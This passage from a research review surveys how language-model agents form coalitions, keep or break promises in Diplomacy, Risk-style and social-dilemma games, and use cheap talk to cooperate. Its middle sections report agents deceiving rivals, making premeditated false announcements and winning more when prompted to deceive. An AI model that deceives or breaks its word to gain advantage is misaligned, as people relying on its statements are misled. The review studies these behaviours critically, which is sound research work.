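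Van Mulders and colleagues also traced each provision back to the manifestos and gave a party more credit the better its pledge survived. The N-VA received 40.0% of the credit, CD&V 31.8% and Open Vld 28.2%. The parties rank in the same order by size, with 35, 19 and 16 of the parliament's 124 seats. But any of the three could have blocked the government, since even the two largest together held only 54 seats, short of a majority.

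The design also favoured the N-VA. Its version of the model played the formateur, although it was instructed to be neutral. The researchers gave the formateur a measure of each party's voting power. In early tests, a formateur without the party training had favoured the moderate parties. The N-VA's lead is therefore weak evidence that its agent bargained better.

### Bargaining skill or prior knowledge?

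A simulated agreement can match the real one without skilful bargaining. The real agreements had been public for years before developers trained these models, so a model could have learned what the parties agreed. It could also do well by copying the manifestos, because governing parties often carry out what they promised. GPT-4 labelled about three-quarters of the German Christian Democrats' statements as at least partly included in the 2013 agreement.

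The Flemish results give some evidence that the model was not simply recalling the real agreement. Of the provisions that first appeared during the talks rather than in the manifestos, 75.4% were absent from the real agreement. If the model had been reciting that agreement, these provisions should often have matched it. The model might still have used its knowledge of the outcome to decide which manifesto pledges to keep.

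Provisions that combined several parties' pledges were absent from the real text slightly less often than those that preserved one party's pledge (41.1% compared with 47.2%). The agents may have found realistic compromises, but a provision that draws on several pledges also has more chances to overlap with the real text. Van Mulders and colleagues did not check the automatic labels against human judgement or compare their system with an untrained one. A stronger test would use a government formed after the model's training ended and compare the agents with a program that only merged the manifestos. Without such a test, these matches are better evidence of political knowledge than of bargaining skill.

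### Detecting agreements in conversation

A partition cannot describe every alliance, because a party may make deals with several others and change them between rounds. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents these deals as a network in which each player is a point and each agreement is a line between two players. The same pair can have several lines. The researchers tested their method on people playing Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players negotiate in private and then move their units simultaneously.

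The method first looks for signs that a conversation changed a player's intentions. GPT-4o picks out the territories that two players mention. A smaller model, built for Meta's Diplomacy-playing system Cicero, then predicts each unit's move with and without the conversation. Suppose it gives Italy's fleet a 15% chance of sailing to the eastern Mediterranean before Italy talks to Austria, and a 70% chance afterwards. If the players also mentioned that area, they may have agreed on the move. A simple statistical classifier then determines whether they did.

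On hand-labelled games, the combined method and GPT-4o alone each found only about half of the real agreements (48% and 47%). But 63% of the agreements the combined method reported were real, compared with 26% for GPT-4o alone, so it produced far fewer false alarms.

The next step estimates which agreements the players will keep. For a deal between Italy and Austria, the score is

(value to Italy × Italy's confidence in Austria) × (value to Austria × Austria's confidence in Italy).

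If Italy becomes half as confident that Austria will cooperate, the score also halves. Kulkarni and colleagues ranked each automatically detected agreement against alternative moves for the same units. Agreements that players later kept ranked first 74% of the time, compared with 26% for agreements they broke.

Players kept 8,344 of the 11,008 agreements that the method detected, but because it makes errors, this is only a rough estimate of how often people honour a deal. The same approach could help researchers track alliances among language-model agents, where a final vote may not show the series of deals that came before it. Researchers would first need to adapt it, because it depends on models trained on many human games of Diplomacy.

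### Majority rule and the smallest winning coalition

A winning coalition is minimal if it needs every member to win the vote. The Baron–Ferejohn model predicts such coalitions, but no published experiment appears to have let language models divide a sum freely under majority rule, so this prediction is untested for them.

The closest evidence comes from Ali's comparison of majority rule with unanimity. None of the 15 deals that passed under majority rule would have passed under unanimity, which required three votes, so each passed with exactly two. These were minimal winning coalitions, but the agents had little opportunity to form any other kind. Only one plan on each menu benefited everybody, and the proposer could not adjust the shares to win over a particular partner. Each game ended after one final vote, so the experiment does not show whether the same two agents would have stayed together.

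Repeated votes provide a little evidence on whether coalitions last. In one small simulation in *LLM Economist*, two workers formed a lasting majority by repeatedly electing each other. *NomicLaw* (2025) had models propose and vote on rules, and measured how often each agent joined or left the winning side from one round to the next. Agents switched sides more in groups of different models than in groups of copies of one model. However, agents may vote for the same rule because they both like it, so a switch does not necessarily mean that an alliance has broken down.

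Weighted voting, in which some parties have more votes than others, would be a harder test of strategic reasoning. Suppose three parties have 49, 48 and 3 votes, and a proposal needs 51. Any two of them can pass it, so the smallest party is as useful a partner as either of the others. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, is therefore the same for all three parties, at 25%. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) defines a party's index as the probability that a randomly chosen coalition includes the party, wins, and would lose without it. An agent that understood this would not offer the smallest party a smaller share just because it had only 3 votes. No study appears to have directly tested whether language models make that mistake when they bargain for votes.

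## Do language models keep promises to rivals?

Language models often break promises to rivals, but a broken promise is not always a lie. Researchers have counted broken promises in board games with a single winner and in short games with known payoffs. One model kept every promise in one game and broke most of its promises in another. Some broken promises were false announcements that the agents had planned, while others left nobody worse off or may have been mistakes.

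Members of a voting coalition can share what they win. When only one player can win, allies need each other for a while but later become rivals, which makes their promises harder to keep.

### Why alliances in Diplomacy are temporary

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power and compete for 34 supply centres, the provinces that sustain armies and fleets. Each power starts with three or four centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players negotiate privately before submitting their orders simultaneously. They can promise each other anything, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

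Players need allies because a single unit cannot dislodge another of equal strength. An attack can succeed if a second unit supports it, and that unit may belong to another player. Two allies can capture centres that neither could take alone. But there are only 34 centres, so they can't both reach 18, and each eventually has a reason to turn on the other unless they settle for a draw. Orders are also simultaneous, so if France and Germany agree to keep out of the province between them, one can march in while the other is still honouring the deal.

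Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy in 2022 by combining a language model with a planning system, after extensive training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributed Cicero's success mainly to superior strategy, not to communication. In Welfare Diplomacy, a 2023 variant of the game, each player gets welfare points for keeping fewer units than its supply centres could sustain, so several players can do well at once if they keep the peace.

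### How often models break promises in Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues built software that describes the board in text, so general-purpose models can play without special training. In their benchmark, the model under test played France, and copies of the 24-billion-parameter model Devstral-Small played the other six powers. To measure reliability, the researchers tracked the promises of four models over eight games each.

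The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge. One copy read France's messages and sorted the promises in them into four types: defence (such as a non-aggression pact), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (a joint attack) and support for another player's units. If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy then read France's next set of orders and judged whether France had kept its word. The table shows the percentage of promises that the second copy judged broken.

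| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. Little of the gap between Gemini and Kimi-K2 comes from the kinds of promises they made. Joint attacks, which all four models usually failed to carry out, made up 48% of Kimi-K2's promises and 25% of Gemini's. But if Kimi-K2 had made Gemini's mix of promises and broken each type as often as it actually did, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

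Duffy and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its reliability. Four models are too few to rule out a relationship, and Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

All four models broke promises of support and joint attack far more often than promises of defence and neutrality. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that would limit their freedom. But the pattern could come from the difficulty of the task. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas a promise of support requires a valid order for the right unit at the right time. The instructions listed a model's own possible moves but not the ways it could support other powers' units, which it had to work out for itself. According to the instructions, it also would not see the full negotiation log when writing orders,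 so it had to carry any agreement forward in its own summary. Between 6% and 14% of the benchmark models' orders were invalid.

Using GPT-4o to judge the promises adds more uncertainty. The researchers told it to count phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as implicit agreements, so a suggestion that nobody accepted could be counted as a broken promise. When they compared three runs of the judge on 50 messages, raw agreement was 84%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.5. All three runs used the same model, so this comparison does not show whether people would agree with its verdicts.

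Maintaining good relations may also restrain a player. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even as it grew. On a scale that rewards survival, territory and early wins, it beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when nobody could send messages (p = 0.021) but by only 0.65 points when they could (p = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues hypothesise that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies. But the change in the gap could easily be due to chance, since their p-values imply that scores varied a great deal between games.

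### Comparing agents with people

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared what people and models say when they negotiate. They had a model label messages from human games for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, sharing information, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of the eight more often tended to gain more supply centres that year, although the correlations were modest, at 0.13 to 0.24. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation.

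The researchers then asked three small models to write the next message in 1,000 negotiations from human games. Magistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 was furthest from it, especially in discussing moves and sharing information. Further training on 18,420 messages by people who later gained centres made all three models sound more human. But the models never played the game, so the researchers could not test whether sounding human would help them win or make them more reliable.

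In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put people and agents in the same games. The game is a small four-player version of Risk, a board game of conquest. The map has four corner regions, and each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions. There are only two such pairs, so any two players want either the same regions or entirely different ones. Even players with different objectives are rivals, because the first to complete an objective wins.

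Once a turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages. Players may agree to leave each other alone, share what they can see of the map, or send each other troops, but nothing enforces these deals.

Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each against three agents. The researchers then ran agent-only games from the same starting positions, using six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and weaker ones. The table compares people with the average agent and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players.

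| Measure | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops from others, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
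| Negotiations that involved deception | – | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People bargained harder than the models. They walked away from about a quarter of their negotiations, and they rarely promised troops but often got others to promise troops to them. Hard bargaining was not the only way to win, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as people did while promising more troops than it was offered.

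The data from O'Neill and colleagues show that people were significantly less reliable partners than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they don't support the paper's broader claim that people were significantly less reliable than the agents in general. The gap of about 5 points between people and the average agent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived others more often than the average agent did, but it also kept more of its agreements. An agent can do both, for example by hiding its objective while respecting a truce. GPT-5.2 checked for deception by comparing an agent's messages with the private reasons it had recorded for them, while a program checked agreements against the agent's later moves. People recorded no private reasons, so researchers could not calculate a deception rate for them.

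### Prompting an agent to deceive

O'Neill and colleagues also changed how one agent negotiated while leaving its opponents unchanged, and tested each change from 162 starting positions.

| Change to one agent | Games won | Agreements kept | Negotiations that involved deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| Could not negotiate | 12.3% | – | – |
| Told to stay with one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |
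| Told to ask for more favourable deals | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Told to seek troops from others | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |

Although negotiation was not binding, an agent that could not negotiate won little more than half as often as when it could. Instructing the agent to deceive helped it most, raising its wins from 36 to 53. The instruction also nearly quadrupled the rate of deception, but the share of agreements the agent kept fell by only about 8 percentage points. Most of the added deception therefore did not involve breaking agreements. The prompt had asked the agent to persuade other players that moves in its own interest were also in theirs, which it could do without breaking any promise.

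These gains are uncertain because the p-values for the three helpful prompts ranged from 0.017 to 0.041, and none would pass a strict correction for testing five changes. The extra wins also meant fewer wins for the unmodified opponents, so the four players could not all have gained from the same prompt.

The game's design also made it easier to get away with deception. Players could see only the actions they took or were the target of, which hid a betrayal from everyone but its victim. Each game was independent, so deceivers didn't carry a bad reputation into later games.

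### Who gains from a broken promise

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified broken promises by their effects on the player who broke them and on the group, because breaking a promise may benefit everyone. They tested nine models in six one-round games with three to five players.

Two of the games illustrate all four categories. In the diner's dilemma, friends split a bill equally. A cheap dish costs 2 and is worth 5 to the person who eats it, while an expensive one costs 8 and is worth 10. In the volunteer's dilemma, if at least one player volunteers, the volunteers get 0 and the others get 1 each. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5. The examples in the table have three players and assume that two of them keep their word.

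| Effect of breaking the promise | Example | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the player without harming the group | Two players promised to volunteer. One backs out and gets 1 instead of 0. | 72.9% |
| Helps the player and harms the group | All promised to order the cheap dish. One orders the expensive dish and gets 6 instead of 3, while the others fall from 3 to 1. | 38.4% |
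| Costs the player and helps the group | One player said it would order the expensive dish but orders the cheap one. It gets 3 instead of 6, while the others rise from 1 to 3. | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | The only player who promised to volunteer backs out, and everyone loses 5. | 19.3% |

Models were about twice as likely to take a harmless opportunity as a harmful one. The last category is probably mostly errors and failed gambles, since a player gains nothing from it if the others do as they said.

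But when two players have promised to volunteer, one can back out safely only if the other still volunteers. If each relies on the other and backs out, nobody volunteers and everyone loses 5.

Overall, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. This figure is weak evidence about their honesty, because the researchers chose the promises. They assigned each model an announcement, told it what the others had announced, and instructed it to maximise its own payout. They covered every possible announcement equally, including foolish ones.

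A player that ignored its own announcement and responded only to the others' would break its promise half the time in the three games with two options, and five-sixths of the time in the three games with six options. Its average across the games would be 66.7%, and GPT-5-mini broke its promises at exactly that rate. The model behaved as though it had promised nothing, as would a player following the instruction to maximise its payout.

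A low rate of broken promises need not mean honesty either. Qwen3-30B broke 29.4% of its promises, the lowest rate of the nine models. In one game, each player's payoff rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with the player's own effort, so a player does best by matching the lowest effort among the others. In about 80% of the scenarios in that game, Qwen3-30B kept a promise even though breaking it would have benefited the model and harmed no one. This may reflect a tendency to keep promises, or the model may simply have repeated the number in the prompt.

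Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the explanations that models gave for 20,428 broken promises. Most of the explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. They conclude that the models were usually maximising payoffs without reflection, not deliberately deceiving anyone. However, the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed the promise and left it out.

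### Deception, a changed plan or a mistake

Researchers can tell a lie from a change of mind only if they know what the agent intended when it made the promise. The Diplomacy results often do not show this. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless Italy withdrew two armies. Italy complied in 1906, and France invaded anyway in 1908. In the private diary extract that Duffy and colleagues give, France explains the military advantages of the invasion but does not say whether it was already planning to invade when it offered peace.

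In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down the action it intended to take and what it planned to announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, and each chose its action after seeing all of them. The researchers called a broken promise premeditated if the agent announced a different action from the one it had privately planned, then took the planned action.

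In groups of identical agents, the rate of broken promises depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in the game that rewards the lowest effort but broke 61.9% in the volunteer's dilemma. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games where GPT-5.2 and Llama broke the most promises, more than 90% of the breaks were premeditated.

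In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken promises were premeditated. In most cases it announced the action it had planned, then switched to another after the others had spoken. Its rate of broken promises rose from 10% in the first round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth. The researchers suggest that it learned to leave the volunteering to others.

A false announcement can be harmless even when it is planned. In the diner's dilemma, Llama and GPT-5.2 agents both broke nearly all their promises, so counting broken promises would make them look equally untrustworthy. But the Llama agents said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, for an average payoff of 2.99. The GPT-5.2 agents said they would order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, and each got a payoff of 2.

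Agents sometimes became more honest with experience. Claude agents broke every promise in the first round of the diner's dilemma, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. But in groups that mixed models, some agents treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

The private plans are the best available evidence of intent, but a model wrote them on request, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plans may not reflect the process that produced the action. Asking separately for an action and an announcement may also have influenced the result by suggesting to agents that the two could differ.

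Agents can also go wrong because they lose track of the game. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tests this in a card game that combines auctions, bargaining and bluffing over 50 to 60 turns. Four players collect sets of four matching animals. To win an animal from a rival, a player can offer money cards face down, and some of these cards are worth nothing. The rival sees the number of cards but not their value, and must either accept or make a hidden counteroffer. After a counteroffer, the players exchange the money, and whoever offered more wins the animal.

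Suppose Ann and Ben each have one horse, and Ann offers Ben two worthless cards for his. If Ben accepts, he gives up his horse for nothing. If he counters with just 10, he wins Ann's horse and she gets the 10. So a bluff makes sense only if the rival is likely to accept, which depends on how much money both players seem to have.

Seven low-cost models played 242 games, some of them against three simple programs. Gemini 3 Flash won 67.9% of its games against three programs at a time, well above the 25% expected if all four players were equally good. But a program that counted cards and estimated its rivals' money outranked the other six models. The models had the same information in their prompts but used it less well. They bid more than they had, bid against themselves, and started trades when they had no money.

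An agent that offers only worthless cards may be bluffing, or it may have forgotten that it has no money, and its rival can't tell which from the offer. Müller and Müller ran their models at low reasoning effort, so higher settings might reduce such errors. Diplomacy makes similar demands on memory, which is another reason a broken promise there may not be a betrayal.

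## Does letting agents talk make them cooperate?

Talking helps language-model agents cooperate when they want the same outcome and only need to know that the others will go along. It helps less reliably when an agent can gain by breaking its word. GPT-5.2 agents, for example, promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. The effect of talking also depends on what agents can already learn from one another's moves and offers.

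### What the theory predicts

Cheap talk is not binding, so agents can always ignore it. If listeners ignore messages, speakers have no reason to choose their words carefully, which in turn gives listeners good reason to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) explains that, in theory, babbling is always possible, but messages can carry information when the parties' interests are sufficiently aligned.

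Suppose a player in a stag hunt announces that it will hunt stag. If the others believe it and hunt stag too, its best choice is to hunt stag as promised. If it plans to hunt hare instead, its payoff doesn't depend on what the others do, so it gains nothing by lying. The others therefore have good reason to believe the message, so talk can move the group from the equilibrium where everyone hunts hare to the better one where everyone hunts stag.

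When two fishing fleets face a prisoner's dilemma only once, each wants the other to believe its promise to limit its catch, whether or not it plans to keep that promise. Honest and dishonest fleets therefore send the same message. Even a fleet that was certain the other would keep its promise would earn more by overfishing.

Talk is more useful when a game is repeated, because mutual restraint can become an equilibrium when players expect to meet again. Constant overfishing is still an equilibrium, so players can use talk to agree on restraint and on how to respond to cheating. The table shows what talk should do in the games below if agents follow the theory.

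| Game | Incentives | Predicted effect of talk |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Each player prefers stag if all the others will hunt it | A large rise in cooperation |
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once or with a known last round | Defecting pays more whatever the others do | None |
| Shared resource over many rounds | Restraint can pay if others respond to overuse | Help in agreeing on a limit, though some temptation remains |
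| Harmony game | Cooperating pays more whatever the other does | None, because players should cooperate anyway |
| Haggling with private information | Each side may gain by misleading the other | Little, unless a claim is credible |

People do not follow this theory exactly. Lorè and colleagues cite experiments in which speakers revealed more than the theory predicts and listeners trusted biased messages too much. Models trained on human writing could plausibly do the same.

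### One-word messages in a stag hunt

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) uses a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the hare hunters get 3 each and the stag hunters get nothing. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile only if a player thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the other three will too.

In one version, each agent broadcast a single word to the group before choosing. This raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% in groups of four different models (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3). In groups of two pairs of related models, cooperation rose from 52.2% to 100%. Agents quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, and Madmoun and Lahlou suggest this is because they did not name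 an action.

The result fits the theory well. Four agents that all hunt hare are already at an equilibrium, although Madmoun and Lahlou interpret the 0% as a complete failure to coordinate. Each agent gets a safe 3 points and would get nothing by switching to stag alone. The messages let the agents move together to an equilibrium where each gets more than three times as many points.

The size of the effect is less certain. The prompt for the message told agents to send a word that would help them coordinate with the others. The version without messages had no such instruction, so some of the increase may come from the instruction rather than the messages. Madmoun and Lahlou also do not report how many stag hunts they ran.

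### When cooperation is costly

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested one-word messages in a game where an agent can gain by defecting. Each of four agents receives 20 tokens a round and chooses how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to its owner and 1.6 to the group. After seeing the contributions, an agent can spend one token to take three away from another agent.

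Agents contributed 71% of their tokens when they could send messages, up from 48% when they could not. Selfish and fully rational players would contribute nothing in a game with a known last round, with or without messages. The agents may have trusted one another more than such players would, or they may have expected others to punish free riders even if doing so lowered the punisher's own payoff.

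Madmoun and Lahlou report that messages nevertheless lowered the average payoff from 184.4 tokens to 127.5, and they conclude that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Their figures cast doubt on this because the games with messages appear to have been shorter. In a second version, where the pot quadrupled, agents with messages contributed everything and averaged 480 tokens. Full contribution pays each agent 80 tokens a round, so 480 is exactly six rounds' worth, whereas ten rounds would pay 800. Without messages, agents contributed 55% and averaged 457.9 tokens, which is more than they could have earned in six rounds at that rate. If the games lasted six rounds with messages and ten without, messages raised the average payoff in the first version from 18.4 to 21.3 tokens a round.

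The second version is also a poor test of whether talk can overcome the temptation to keep one's tokens. When the pot quadruples, a player gets back one token for each token contributed, and so loses nothing by contributing. Messages also raised cooperation from 0% to 100% among OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, but only in this version.

### Agreeing on a catch limit

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In its fishing version, a lake can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, learn what everyone caught, and then talk freely. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake refills. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses and the fishing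 ends. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

Suppose one agent catches 20 tons while the others catch 10 each. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80, and the group can refill the lake by catching only 6 tons each the next month. The agent that overfished gains 10 tons and then loses 4, while the others each lose 4. A group can discourage this by setting a limit and responding when someone exceeds it, and both are easier if its members can talk.

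Piatti and colleagues removed the conversations for the four models that had sustained the resource for the full year in more than 10% of their runs. Averaged across the three versions of the game, the share of individual decisions above the sustainable level rose from about 24% to about 45%. They report this as agents overusing the resource by 22%, but that figure is the percentage-point increase in the share of such decisions, not the increase in the amount of the resource used.

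Removing conversation affected the models differently. For GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, it raised the average share of excessive decisions from 16% to 48%. For Qwen-110B, it lowered the share in all three versions, including from 57% to 25% in the pasture version.

More frequent overuse did not always ruin the resource. Without conversation, groups survived about one month less on average (p = 0.109) and harvested slightly less, but both differences could be due to chance. In the fishing version, GPT-4o agents exceeded the sustainable level in fewer than 1% of decisions with conversation and in 32% without it, yet the fish lasted all 12 months either way. Some agents can take more than their share without exhausting the lake if others take less. In the river version, however, GPT-4o groups survived for 9.2 months with conversation and 2.4 months without it.

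In most conversations, the agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. In one, a GPT-4 agent noted that the group had caught 49 tons, close to the maximum of 50, and another agent proposed a joint limit of 40.

Talking may have helped partly by letting the agents work out a sustainable limit, whether or not they treated it as binding. In a separate test on a wider range of models, Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the limit and warning that the resource would shrink if everyone exceeded it. This lengthened survival by an average of four months.

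### Talking after the first harvest

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. As before, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo sustained the fish population for 12 months, while the smaller models exhausted it within two. DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, also lasted the full year and harvested 99.5% of the maximum sustainable catch. Curvo and colleagues did not repeat the test without conversation, so the 22% figure still comes only from the original experiment.

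Their mixed groups show why it matters when agents get to talk. When all five agents ran on GPT-4o mini, each caught 20 tons in the first month, and the lake was empty before anyone could speak. When one GPT-4o mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it also overfished at first. A DeepSeek agent then suggested a limit of 10 tons each, the GPT-4o mini agent agreed and cut its catch, and the lake lasted the full year in every run.

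When the group included two GPT-4o mini agents, both reduced their catch after the first conversation, but the lake lasted 12 months in only one of three runs. When it included three or four, the first harvest usually destroyed the stock. The GPT-4o mini agents could see the other agents' smaller catches as well as read their messages, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the messages.

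### Steadier play in repeated games

Lorè and colleagues measured how often agents in two-party games changed their action from one round to the next. They used four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and had copies of the same model play each other. In each of ten rounds, each agent chose action A or B without knowing how long the game would last. In half of the 19,200 games, both agents sent a one-sentence message before each choice.

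Messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9% of possible occasions. They also raised the average payoff in each of the four games by 0.40 to 1.04 points per agent per round, on a scale from 0 to 5. Both agents chose A, the cooperative action, more often.

Results from the harmony game suggest that these gains did not come from solving a strategic problem. Two players who both choose A get 5 points each, and two who both choose B get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 3 and the other gets 1. A is therefore always the better choice, and players don't need to talk to see that. Yet without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B agents switched actions 99.8% of the time. Most pairs alternated in step between A and B, averaging 2.5 points each per round instead of a possible 5. With messages, the switching rate fell to 9.3%.

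In this case, talking stopped the agents from alternating, a habit that had hurt their own results. Lorè and colleagues note that the alternation would fit a tendency to avoid repeating the most recent output, but they did not test this explanation.

Switching fell by 38.7 percentage points in the stag hunt, 43.5 in harmony and 45.8 in the prisoner's dilemma, although the theory predicts a much greater effect in the stag hunt than in harmony. These figures don't directly measure cooperation, since an agent that defects in every round never switches.

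Most of the average reduction came from two models. Switching fell by 83.2 points for Qwen and 73.5 for Granite, but by only 14.5 for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. Lorè and colleagues also described each game in six ways, for example as a business decision or a team project. Messages made play significantly less steady in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, all of which involved social or team settings.

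### Do the words themselves matter?

An agent may respond to what a message means, or the extra text in its prompt may change its behaviour whatever the text is about. To separate these possibilities, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games, replaced only the latest message, and read off the model's probability of choosing A. From these probabilities they calculated expected switching, the chance that the agent's choices in two successive rounds would differ. For example, if the probability of A is 0.9 in one round and 0.8 in the next, expected switching is

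0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, or 26%.

The table shows how much three kinds of text reduced expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. A negative number means the text increased expected switching.

| Latest text | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

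Message content clearly affected Qwen's play. Unrelated text made its play somewhat steadier, but the same text presented as the partner's message made it less steady than no message. The first and third rows allow a fair comparison of content because both texts appear to come from the partner, and they differ by 21 points. Falcon responded to unrelated text about as much as to a real message, so the presence of any text could explain the effect of its partner's latest message.

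Expected switching also fell by 13.1 points when the researchers showed a Qwen agent its own message as if its partner had written it. The partner's real message reduced switching by about as much, so Qwen did not need to learn its partner's particular plan. This may be because two copies of the same model tend to write similar messages.

In the replays, the latest message had almost no effect on Granite, even though messages greatly reduced its switching over whole games. The replays used histories from games in which the agents had already been talking, so earlier messages may have led Granite to adopt a steady pattern that did not depend on the latest one.

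For Gemma and Granite, the effect of a message also depended on what the partner had just done. A selfish message made play steadier than a cooperative one after some moves and less steady after others.

The stag-hunt experiment did not compare the agents' messages with irrelevant words. The agents preferred "stag" to vaguer words, which suggests that meaning mattered there, but giving them random words would test this better.

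### Bargaining with and without words

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* examines talk between a buyer and a seller who can also communicate through their offers. The seller makes goods for 30 each, and the buyer can resell them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 or 40 units. They take turns offering a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and in the main experiment they can add messages in ordinary language. A buyer that expects high demand may benefit from pretending to expect low demand, so the seller has reason to distrust what it says.

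When the agents could send messages, they agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit, before accounting for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for fully rational players. The prompts gave each party a discount factor, which reduced the value of a deal with each round of delay. At a factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first, and at 0.7 it is worth 49%. Depending on the factors in their prompts, delay cost the agents 21% to 34% of the possible profit. The real loss could be much lower, since language models may need only seconds for a round.

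The researchers then ran another 2,160 negotiations in which the agents could exchange only structured offers. The main patterns held, including which companies' models tended to favour the buyer. The agents therefore did not need conversation to bargain, although they may have done somewhat better with it.

The agents' opening offers help explain why they could manage without talking. When buyers moved first, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average, and those with low demand asked for 41.6. A seller could often infer the buyer's private information from the quantity alone.

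Removing conversation did change how buyers and sellers split the profit. When GPT-5-mini negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% with conversation to 51.3% without it. With Google's stronger models, the split shifted in the seller's favour. Conversation may therefore affect the price an agent gets even when the agent doesn't need it to reach a deal.

Talk matters most when agents cannot get the same information from each other's actions. In the stag hunt, a group that has always hunted hare has no evidence that anyone would join a hunt for stag, and a single word can provide that evidence. On a shared lake, agents can see that one of them caught 10 tons, but not whether that agent considers 10 tons the limit for everyone. They can state the limit in conversation, though they may still have to enforce it. In the supply-chain negotiations, a numerical offer already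 contains the proposed terms and may reveal private information, so talk adds less. It may add more when a contract has many terms to trade.

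## How do private channels, message limits and delays change the outcome?

Language-model agents cooperate more when the whole group can read their messages than when they can only write to one another in private. All six models in the main experiment comparing the two showed this pattern, but that experiment is a single study with few trials. Limits on messages and time have less consistent effects, which depend on the model, what the agents already know about each other, and how the prompt describes the deadline. Most of the experiments on limits and delays had only two parties.

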